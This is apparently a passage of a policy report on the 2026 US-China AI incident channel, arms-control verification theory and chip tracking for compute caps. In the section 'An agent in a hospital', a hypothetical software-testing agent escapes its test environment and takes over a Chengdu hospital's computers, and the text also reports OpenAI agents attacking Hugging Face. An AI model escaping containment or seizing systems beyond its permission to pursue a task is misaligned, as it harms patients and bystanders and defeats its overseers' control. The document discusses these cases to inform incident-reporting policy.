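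The two governments then published separate lists of results. The American one is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose passage on AI appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese one is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). On AI they are nearly the same, but they differ in ways that matter:

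| Subject | American text | Chinese text in English |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

According to the White House, the presidents also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China continued to write "AI". Asked about the agreement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respects the American choice of term, as Global Times reported in *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

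The wording matters because a future official could use its ambiguity to keep quiet about an accident. Researchers use "superintelligence" for something nobody has yet built, so on a literal reading the channel would have nothing to report. But Trump uses the word for AI as a whole, so the two governments probably mean the same thing.

Neither list contains a limit on any model, chip or use. The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) found no major breakthrough from the summit, though analysts told CBS News that working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

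The two governments also give different accounts of the conversation. In the Chinese account of the White House talks, reprinted in Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Trump said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. That is quite different from leaving it exactly where it is, though he may well have said both.

### Shenzhen and the missing round

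EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent spoke at a gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he expected the two governments to share their methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Testing before release was new, as the September lists include only an exchange of views and the channel.

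Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. According to the Chinese account, the two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* notes that the White House had not published its own account by 20 November.

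The larger claims came from the American side on 20 November. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find that promise in any written statement from the meeting. Trump told reporters that the technology might be "too super" and that he and Xi had agreed "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a significant change for Trump, but nobody had said what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how each country would apply them. The guardrails are best understood as one president's announced intention. Xi's published remarks from Shenzhen are compatible with that intention but don't mention it.

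It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. It was still ahead on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Korea Times had taken the "next exchange" in the White House text to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the round took place within an hour that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran. But the Chinese-language list in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) gives November as the date of the next *duihua*, or dialogue, which suggests a session of officials rather than the presidents' meeting. Neither government had publicly described such a session by 24 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

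### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is the most concrete AI agreement between the two governments, and notification is one of the least demanding kinds of rule. If they can't make the channel work, they are unlikely to manage a cap on training runs.

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 hotline was actually a teleprinter line. The American and Soviet governments agreed on its cable route and languages in a memorandum, and each side promised to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The public texts on the AI channel contain no comparable details.

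They don't define an incident, and the experts VOA interviewed suggested different tests. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would start with an autonomous agent that gets into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to care about serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's test catches an accident early but could produce many warnings, since agents may often get into other people's computers. Chan's test would produce few warnings, but some would come only after patients had been hurt.

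Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has some reason to report an accident, if only to show that it meant no harm, but it is unlikely to warn of its own attack. The channel could still carry warnings about criminals or terrorists, whom both governments want to stop.

Bessent has spoken of each side warning about serious incidents involving "its models", in EconoTimes' paraphrase. That would be difficult with open-weights models. If a gang in a third country downloaded Moonshot's Kimi K3 and used it to attack an American hospital, Moonshot couldn't see what the gang did with its copy. The Chinese government would therefore have nothing to report, and the hospital would know about the attack first.

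A government also can't report incidents it doesn't know about. Triolo points out that both countries first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for telling each other. Both have parts of such systems. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But that office doesn't deal with Beijing, and an AI agent that escapes but injures nobody may not count as a critical incident. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure an hour to report a serious incident and most other operators four hours. These rules were written for the victims of an attack, so a company whose agent had broken into someone else's system might not think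 of them.

Nobody has said publicly who will answer the line. Triolo thinks it needs technical staff, perhaps from the existing AI safety institutions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a wider problem. Responsibility for AI is split among many bodies, and each government needs a counterpart that can define risk thresholds, judge what a model can do and speak with authority. An engineer at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, could judge a log file but couldn't reassure a general, and Bessent could reach Trump but would need somebody to explain the log file.

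A hotline may go unanswered even when it is staffed. The two defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. On 4 February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined the call. Chinese leaders seem to refuse to talk as a way of showing anger, while the Americans want a line that works best when both sides are angry.

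The receiver's duties are the least discussed part. A 1971 American-Soviet agreement shows what they might look like. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The owner of the weapon had to try to make it harmless. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side had to act to reduce the chance of being misunderstood. An AI version could oblige the sender to stop its agent and the receiver to acknowledge the message, pass it to whoever is defending the network, and wait a fixed time before retaliating. The last duty would be hard to accept, since a country under attack would have to trust a message from the country the attack came from while it waited.

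### An agent in a hospital

In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing an agent that finds flaws in software. On a Friday night, the agent gets out of the test environment and takes over computers at a hospital in Chengdu to continue its task. The hospital's laboratory system slows down, and doctors postpone operations.

1. On Saturday morning the hospital's technicians find the intruder. The traffic comes from rented servers in Singapore. They report it within the hours that Chinese law allows, so by the afternoon Beijing knows about the attack but not who is behind it.
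2. On Tuesday the company notices odd entries in its logs and shuts the agent down. It needs another day to work out which hospital the agent entered.
3. On Wednesday it tells the US government, although it isn't sure that any law requires this.
4. On Thursday officials argue about whether one hospital and no deaths amount to an incident. Someone from an intelligence agency objects that a detailed warning would show China what American models can do.
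5. On Friday the warning goes out.

The delays are plausible. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack ended on July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI concluded only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. Both companies were American, and neither had to wait for a government decision.

In the Chengdu case, Beijing would have spent six days with evidence of an attack on a hospital and no explanation. The warning would come after the agent had stopped, too late to do much for the patients, but it might still prevent retaliation.

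A useful message would say that a company's agent had escaped, that no government had sent it, and when it had stopped. It would list the addresses the agent used so that Chinese technicians could look for it in other networks. It wouldn't need to describe the model's abilities or the fault that allowed the escape. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A short standard form would help protect that information.

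Chinese officials could check some of this. If the list included addresses that the hospital had found but not published, and the traffic stopped when the Americans said it did, the sender clearly knew about the intrusion. Neither fact would prove that the intrusion was an accident, because a spy agency caught inside the hospital could send the same message as an excuse. A warning would be more convincing if it arrived before the victim had noticed anything, which is another reason to set the threshold low.

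Bessent describes a channel for each side to warn the other. In this case the victim knew first, so a way to ask questions would have been more useful to Beijing. On Saturday a Chinese official could have sent the Singapore addresses to Washington, and American officials could have asked the cloud provider and the main AI companies whose they were. That might have saved three or four days. But on Saturday the Americans could truthfully have answered only "we don't know", which would look like a lie to a suspicious reader. The two sides would need to practise with small incidents before either relied on the other's answers in a large one.

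If the agent were Chinese and the hospital were in Ohio, the same steps would apply, except that the Chinese state can order a company to hand over its logs the same day. But it also has a history of hiding bad news, as Drexel and Kelley emphasise.

### What each government says it wants

The day before he announced joint guardrails, Trump told the APEC leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) also quotes him as calling AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that need careful management. He seems to object mainly to rules written by an international body or voted on by many countries, rather than to a deal between two presidents. He described the guardrails as something for "the two of us".

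Fear of falling behind limits what such a deal could contain. In the same press conference, Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins" and described the United States as first and China as second, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. His reading fits nearly everything American officials have said since May. That aim would allow warnings and shared tests, but hardly a cap that let China catch up.

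It is unclear why Trump changed his tone in November. KJZZ mentions a growing number of technology outages in the United States, after which he replaced the White House cyber director. It also mentions that voters in both parties oppose unlimited building of data centres. If domestic pressure was the reason, he may return to his earlier tone once the outages stop.

China's public position has been steadier. Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* summarizes Xi as saying in Washington that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and should work together to prevent its misuse. "Guarding against each other" presumably refers to chip controls. Xi's call for human control commits China to little, because he hasn't said which decisions a human must make or how anyone would know that a human had made them. Still, it gives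 American negotiators a phrase to build on.

Beijing is no keener than Washington to slow AI development. In May, Guo spoke of promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance, and Xi neither asked for nor offered a slowdown in his published remarks from Washington and Shenzhen. Chinese state television also distinguished security threats from mere competition, which suggests the same position. Trump was probably right about China's position on this point.

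The two governments disagree mainly over who should make the rules. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China supported an international AI institution within the UN framework, where it can count on the support of many developing countries. It also opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, has more to lose if the rules are put to a vote.

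### Who signed what elsewhere

The record of the larger civilian meetings reflects this disagreement, though the first of them went well:

| Forum | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| UN General Assembly resolutions, March and July 2024 | Led the first, co-sponsored the second | Co-sponsored the first, led the second |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
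| Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Vote on members of the UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Against | In favour |

At Bletchley Park in Britain, the United States and China both signed a warning that AI could cause serious, "even catastrophic", harm. The UN resolutions dealt with safe AI and with helping poorer countries to use it, and left out military uses. Both governments could sign the Delhi declaration because it was voluntary and general, so their signatures there are weaker evidence of agreement than those at Bletchley.

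A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created the UN's 40-member scientific panel, which is meant to assess evidence about AI much as the IPCC does for climate change, and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss AI policy. The Dialogue's first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can impose rules, but the United States still voted against the panel's membership and called the panel an overreach. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. The United States is unlikely to join a body based in China while Trump is denouncing "globalist regulation".

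Progress on catastrophic risk therefore depends mostly on talks between the United States and China. These talks exclude everyone else who could be hurt, but only two governments have to agree.

### Can rivals agree, then?

The United States and China can reach some agreement on AI even as they compete. Trump and Xi agreed on the channel during a dispute over chips, and they met cordially in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened its restrictions again. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation hard, but he still sees value in talks as a confidence-building measure.

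The agreement is weak evidence of how much either government fears AI, because a government could have signed it out of serious fear or to get a friendly headline. The Chinese list of eight understandings places AI between drug enforcement and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta. Summits need results, and a promise to talk is easy to make.

Three years of slow progress does not prove that the AI talks have failed, since the Incidents at Sea Agreement took four years from proposal to signature. But the US and Soviet navies ended up with detailed rules, while the AI talks have passed from diplomats to trade negotiators and lost two years along the way. AI models have also changed more during the talks than destroyers did while the naval agreement was being negotiated.

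Nobody has yet tested whether either government would give up something it wants, because neither appears to have proposed a cap for the other to accept or refuse. No warning is known to have been sent through the channel either, so there is no evidence about whether the two would keep even this promise when doing so was embarrassing.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Asia Society expects a layered set of technical exchanges and narrow measures to take a year or two of work. By that standard, two named offices, a written threshold and a date for a test message would be a good, if modest, result in Miami.

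## What verification is and how much of it is enough

The two governments could confirm that the incident channel works by sending a test message, but to check whether the other reports accidents when it should, each would need a way to learn about accidents the other had kept quiet. Every other promise about AI raises the same problem of detecting hidden violations, and dealing with it is usually called verification.

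### Watching, checking and trusting

Monitoring means collecting information about what another party does. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party keeps a specific commitment. If an American satellite photographs a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, that is monitoring. The photograph helps with verification only if China has promised something about data centres and an analyst can tell from the image whether the building breaks the promise. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a Cold War attack on American arms control policy, argued that officials had confused the two by assuming that a country able to observe Soviet missiles could also detect Soviet cheating.

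Transparency is how much a state or a company lets others see. A developer that publishes its safety tests is transparent, but nobody has checked the results. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that the European Union, the United States and China have all introduced rules or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems, and that these reports don't replace outside checks.

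Trust is the willingness to rely on a promise without checking it. Verification reduces how much trust a government needs, though never to zero. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party "greater confidence" that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. This definition leaves open how much confidence a government should require.

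### A breach that matters, found in time

No agreement is 100 percent verifiable, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), so arms controllers accepted a lower standard. A study published by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reviewed almost 40 years of arms control and concluded that the only standard that can keep a verification system workable is the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes nearly the same test from Paul Nitze, who negotiated for the United States on medium-range missiles in the 1980s. Nitze added that the response should deny the cheater the benefit of the violation.

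The time available is the breakout time, which a state needs, after it starts to break a rule, to gain an advantage that others cannot undo. Verification is adequate when

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

This is much weaker than catching every breach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would prohibit most training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre with 40,000 H100 chips, at the speed assumed earlier, would pass that limit in about 17 hours, and inspectors are unlikely to notice within a day. But the resulting model would be no better than many that already exist. To match the hypothetical frontier run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the data centre would have to keep training for three months. A system that noticed the undeclared work after four weeks would be too late to prevent the breach, but it would still catch the run before it reached that scale.

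That margin shrinks as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency cited earlier, the three-month run would take about ten days after two years, so a four-week delay in detecting it would be far too long. Naval negotiators between the world wars had more time to detect violations, because a battleship took years to build.

A standard that tolerates small breaches is also more likely to survive ordinary mistakes. Deep Cuts, an arms control project, notes that some violations come from field commanders who don't know the details of an agreement. Few agreements would last if every such mistake counted as a reason to leave.

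Governments disagree about which breaches matter. According to SIPRI, the idea of "adequate" verification in the 1960s and 1970s went with a belief that small changes mean little when both sides already have huge arsenals. The stricter idea of "effective" verification in the 1980s came from people who thought that even a slight superiority was worth having. The Heritage Foundation took the second view and argued that Soviet violations, including a new missile and a tracking radar, had often been militarily significant.

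The same dispute would arise over AI. Someone who believes that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage will regard a few months' head start as fatal and demand nearly perfect verification, while someone who expects the follower to catch up within four to seven months, as it has recently, can accept a good deal of undetected cheating. Disagreements about inspectors and sensors may therefore stem from disagreements about how AI will develop.

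### How likely detection has to be

In the payoff table at L = 100, a state gets −1 if both sides restrain themselves, 4 if it races alone and −9 if both race. Suppose the two have agreed on restraint and one is thinking of cheating. With probability p, the other side notices in time and starts racing too. The cheat can then expect

−9p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 13p.

Compliance pays when −1 is at least 4 − 13p, so p must be at least 5/13, or about 38 percent.

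Compared with complying, a state would gain 5 by cheating undetected and lose 8 if caught. An agreement can therefore hold even if cheating would more likely than not go undetected.

The figure depends on how much the potential cheat fears a disaster. For other values of L in the same table, the condition is

p ≥ (10 − 0.05L) / (10 + 0.03L).

At L = 50 the chance of detection must be at least 65 percent, but at L = 150 it need only be 17 percent. At L = 200 or above, a state would comply without any monitoring, as long as its rival did too. The amount of verification a state needs depends on its rival's fear, not its own. American negotiators would therefore have to guess how worried Xi is, and Chinese negotiators would have to guess how worried Trump is.

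The chance of detection also grows over time. If monitoring has a 15 percent chance each month of exposing a secret training run, and the months are independent, the chance over three months is 1 − 0.85³, or 39 percent. That just meets the threshold, although a discovery in the last week might come too late to count.

A 38 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a rational cheat, but it seems low to the side that keeps its word. If the rival cheats anyway, the honest state can expect a payoff of about −13.3, worse than the −9 from an open race. But mutual restraint is so much better than racing that the honest state should still prefer the agreement unless it thinks the chance of cheating is above about 65 percent. All of this assumes that the honest state responds when it detects a breach, which governments often don't do.

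### When the alarm is false

The monitoring described so far errs only by missing violations, but real systems also raise false alarms. For example, a data centre training a large weather model might look from outside like one training a forbidden general-purpose model.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in any year that the rival is cheating. The system raises an alarm in 80 percent of the years in which the rival cheats, and in 5 percent of the years in which it doesn't. Over 1,000 such years:

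- The rival cheats in 100 years, and the alarm goes off in 80 of them.
- The rival complies in 900 years, and the alarm goes off in 45 of them.

Of the 125 alarms, 80 (64 percent) are correct. A government that responded to every alarm by racing would wreck a sound agreement in about one of every three alarms.

The problem of false alarms gets worse if the agreement works, because a larger share of alarms are then false. If deterrence brought the chance of cheating down to 1 percent a year, only 14 percent of the same system's alarms would be correct. Over ten years in which the rival complied fully, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40 percent.

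False alarms also make compliance less attractive. If false alarms start a race in 5 percent of compliant years, the value of complying falls from −1 to −1.4, and the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises from 38 to 42 percent.

A follow-up inspection solves most of this problem. If it were as accurate as the first check and its mistakes were independent, two alarms in a row would be right about 97 percent of the time, given the 10 percent starting point. For rivals, the right to ask questions and visit a suspicious site may therefore be worth more than sharper satellite images.

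### Why states refuse to be watched

Even though checking is useful, two states that want an agreement almost never give each other's inspectors unrestricted access. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain this with a model in which one state may arm in secret and the other may respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own.

Ignoring the discount that the model applies to later payoffs, an agreement can deter cheating when

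[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by having a deal, G is how much better off a state is if it cheats successfully than if it is punished, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is the largest reward available for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheating state loses it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

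With invented values of S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, the detection rate must be at least 33 percent for a secret programme with a 10 percent chance of success per period. If faster technology doubles the chance of success to 20 percent, the required rate rises to 88 percent.

Coe and Vaynman reach the counterintuitive conclusion that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The state could open itself up until detection was good enough, and lose nothing by it. But real inspections also reveal other things, such as where a base is vulnerable or how few weapons it holds. Beyond some level of openness, the inspecting state learns so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the agreement. If proving compliance requires more openness than that, this transparency-security trade-off rules out any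 deal.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their most striking case. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons also ran his personal security. Inspecting either could therefore reveal how he was protected. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

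By their account, enough inspectors could have settled the matter, because the American-led Iraq Survey Group did so at modest cost. But that group worked after the invasion had removed the government it was investigating, so its success is weak evidence of what inspectors could have achieved before. The model also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm about an innocent state, yet the Iraq war looks very much like the result of one.

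A state may want to hide weakness as well as strength. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had run so low, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen how little Britain had, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. China might refuse to let Americans count its AI chips for a similar reason, if it had embarrassingly few.

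Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect a state and report only whether it complied, though both sides would have to trust the third party. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better sensors won't necessarily help, because a tool that detects violations more reliably may also be better for espionage.

### Is AI in the hardest class?

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and so how much else an inspector would see. They applied these to 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time:

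| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: the superpowers agreed limits | Warships and aircraft: states agreed limits, and checked them by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since 1970: limits almost never emerged |

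Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons are an example. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on banning them between 1978 and 1989 and all three failed, although they reached agreements on missiles in the same period. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspections might have settled which spacecraft counted as weapons, but the Reagan administration told Congress that they could reveal too much about other American systems.

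In their conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe also put AI in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". An inspector can't tell military software from civilian software without studying its inner workings, and a state that allowed this might give away secrets about many other systems.

That is plausible for AI as a whole, but it is an extrapolation, because AI is not among their 24 technologies. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity, and much of AI resembles those more than it resembles a battleship.

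What an inspector has to distinguish depends on the rule. A cap on the size of training runs would apply to civilian and military models alike, so the inspector wouldn't need to tell them apart. The inspector would only need to check whether a run was too big, and tens of thousands of chips are hard to hide. Inspection could still expose trade secrets, customers' data and perhaps military work held in the data centre. Such a cap therefore has more in common with limits on warships than with limits on cyber weapons. A promise not to publish a model's weights is even easier to check. By contrast, a rule that armed forces may use a general-purpose model for logistics but not for choosing targets falls in the dead zone.

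Vaynman and Volpe would regulate behaviour when states can't check limits on a capability, because others can observe the behaviour's effects. They admit that under this approach a state can respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a bank, but not for an engineered virus.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, and think that countries with enough political will could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to very soon. Most of the technical methods need years of research, but physical access to data centres can often replace them. This makes the trade-off difficult, because physical access is what rivals least want to give.

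### Four agreements put to the test

In 1964 the United States proposed a missile freeze that inspectors would verify. The Soviet Union refused the inspectors, and American officials privately doubted that the United States could accept them either. Washington had dropped the demand by the time of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced a first agreement in 1972. Each side relied instead on its own satellites and other remote intelligence collection, known as national technical means.

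Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence found that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites, but by 1971 the missiles sat in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre. Both explanations are probably right. A simpler explanation is that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, and China could raise the same objection to an early cap on AI.

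The SALT negotiators limited launchers, such as silos and submarines, because satellites could count launchers better than they could count missiles. That made the agreement checkable, but it let both sides put more warheads on each missile. A cap on compute would similarly let both sides improve their training methods. The SALT treaties also never defined the term "national technical means", which SIPRI thought was bound to cause misunderstanding.

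The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed more verification because the missiles it covered sat on mobile launchers that could move at night. The United States proposed inspections anytime and anywhere, then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. It eventually limited its demand for permanent monitoring to one Soviet production plant, which made a permitted missile whose first stage was identical to that of a banned one. American engineers built an X-ray device for the plant's gate. It measured the second stage, where the two missiles differed, without opening the missile's canister.

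This is the best precedent for AI because a narrower question reduced the trade-off. But it also took a political change, in which Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were mostly hiding disorganisation and overruled them. The treaty's inspections also did not reveal everything. According to The Foreign Service Journal, the United States learned only in 1990 that Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany had SS-23 missiles, a type the Soviet Union had agreed to eliminate. Those countries were not parties to the treaty, so it was unclear whether this was a violation.

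The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. The Soviet Union hid much of its weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. American officials suspected the truth, Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and the argument went on until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's role in 1992. There was plenty of monitoring, but no agreed way to establish whether a suspicion was correct. Even after learning about the Soviet programme, the United States opposed stronger checks, mainly to protect its own biodefence research.

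Verification failed differently in Iraq before 1991, because inspectors were there. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked and accounted for the nuclear material that Iraq declared. But Iraq was also trying to enrich uranium with undeclared equipment, some of it at Tuwaitha, the complex the inspectors visited. American intelligence missed the extent of the programme too. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq's defeat gave them much wider access.

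An on-site inspection shows only one place at one time, according to The Foreign Service Journal, and Iraq chose which places inspectors saw. The Iraq case also shows a limit of Vaynman and Volpe's theory. The theory correctly predicts that states will accept nuclear inspections, since inspecting a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft. But cheating may still go undetected under an agreement that states are willing to sign.

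### From a goal to a claim that somebody can check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. The first is to establish that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules, which requires confirming that a model came from the training run the developer described and that its test results are genuine. The second is to establish that there are no undeclared uses, which requires accounting for all the work in known data centres and looking for hidden ones. In Iraq, the IAEA did the equivalent of the first job and missed what the second would have found.

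Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this, from features built into chips to whistleblowers and spies. If the six were fully independent and each had only a 10 percent chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 47 percent chance, above the 38 percent from the payoff table. The real chances are unknown, though, and the researchers expect that states could get around the technical methods until research advances substantially.

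They also warn that a rule can be perfectly verifiable and still miss its purpose. "No AI system should help terrorists make a virus" is a goal, and nobody can inspect a goal. A rule might say that developers must test every model above a certain size before releasing it. An inspector could then check some specific claims:

- The model that was tested came out of the declared training run.
- It scored below the agreed danger level.
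- The developer released that model and not an altered one.
- No other run of that size took place.

All four could be true of a model that helps terrorists anyway, if the test was a poor one.

Turning goals into "concrete, checkable claims" is also a central theme of *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The Safe AI Forum published this paper by Chinese and Western researchers on 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches.

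The three might differ in how they check a developer's claim that it released the model it had tested. Under oversight, auditors would watch the test and compare the two models. With a proof, the developer would supply mathematical evidence that the models were the same. With infrastructure, the chips or the data centre would keep a record that the developer couldn't alter.

Proof is attractive because it could ease the trade-off, as the X-ray device did. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on a Tsinghua University site, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. But a proof about a declared training run can't reveal undeclared runs. To detect undeclared ones, a government still needs inspectors, informants or some way to track chips.

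Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. They also discuss how to develop the tools so that both countries trust them, which is difficult. American engineers designed the X-ray device for the INF Treaty and explained it in detail to their Soviet counterparts, but the Soviet side later accused the Americans of taking images several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

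## Checking limits on chips and large training runs

The X-ray device for the INF Treaty inspected large objects that left a known factory through a known gate. Nothing in AI is that easy to inspect, but chips come closest, so most research on verifying AI agreements starts with them.

### Why inspectors would start with chips

A developer needs data, methods, skilled people, electricity and chips to train a frontier model. Data and methods take up almost no space, and electricity has many other uses. AI chips are specialised physical objects that few companies can make, and Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that produce the most advanced ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a comparison with the chemical weapons treaty, which controls the ingredients of a poison gas as well as the gas itself.

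The number of chips also sets a ceiling on what a developer can do:

compute = number of chips × useful speed × time

At the speed assumed earlier, 3,000 H100s could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. An inspector who knew that a state had no more than 3,000 unsupervised H100s could conclude that it couldn't secretly exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. In a year it could reach nearly 4 × 10²⁵, so limiting unsupervised chips only delays a larger run. The limit also becomes less useful as training methods improve.

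Scher and Thiergart would track the chips rather than the buildings they are in. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and in 2024 more than 80 percent of their electricity went to work other than AI. From a distance, a hall of AI chips also looks much like any other computer hall.

### Counting the chips

If the United States and China agreed to cap each training run at 10²⁵ FLOP, the cap would be well below what the largest runs use today, but ten times the main limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement.

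Each government would first declare its AI data centres, their owners, and the number and type of chips in each. Inspectors could compare this declaration with manufacturers' sales records. They could also ask whether the declared use fits the owner's line of business, a check that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes for export controls. For example, a construction company that declared 5,000 AI chips would need to explain why it has them.

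Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and look for a random sample of the listed chips. They could leave cameras pointed at the racks and watch the gates, so that nobody could move the chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart think a registry and inspections could be running within a year, and joint monitoring of the gates within two. The inspectors would learn how much computing power a country has and where it is, but not what the chips are doing. Even that information is sensitive, so Scher and Thiergart advise governments to build AI data centres away from military bases.

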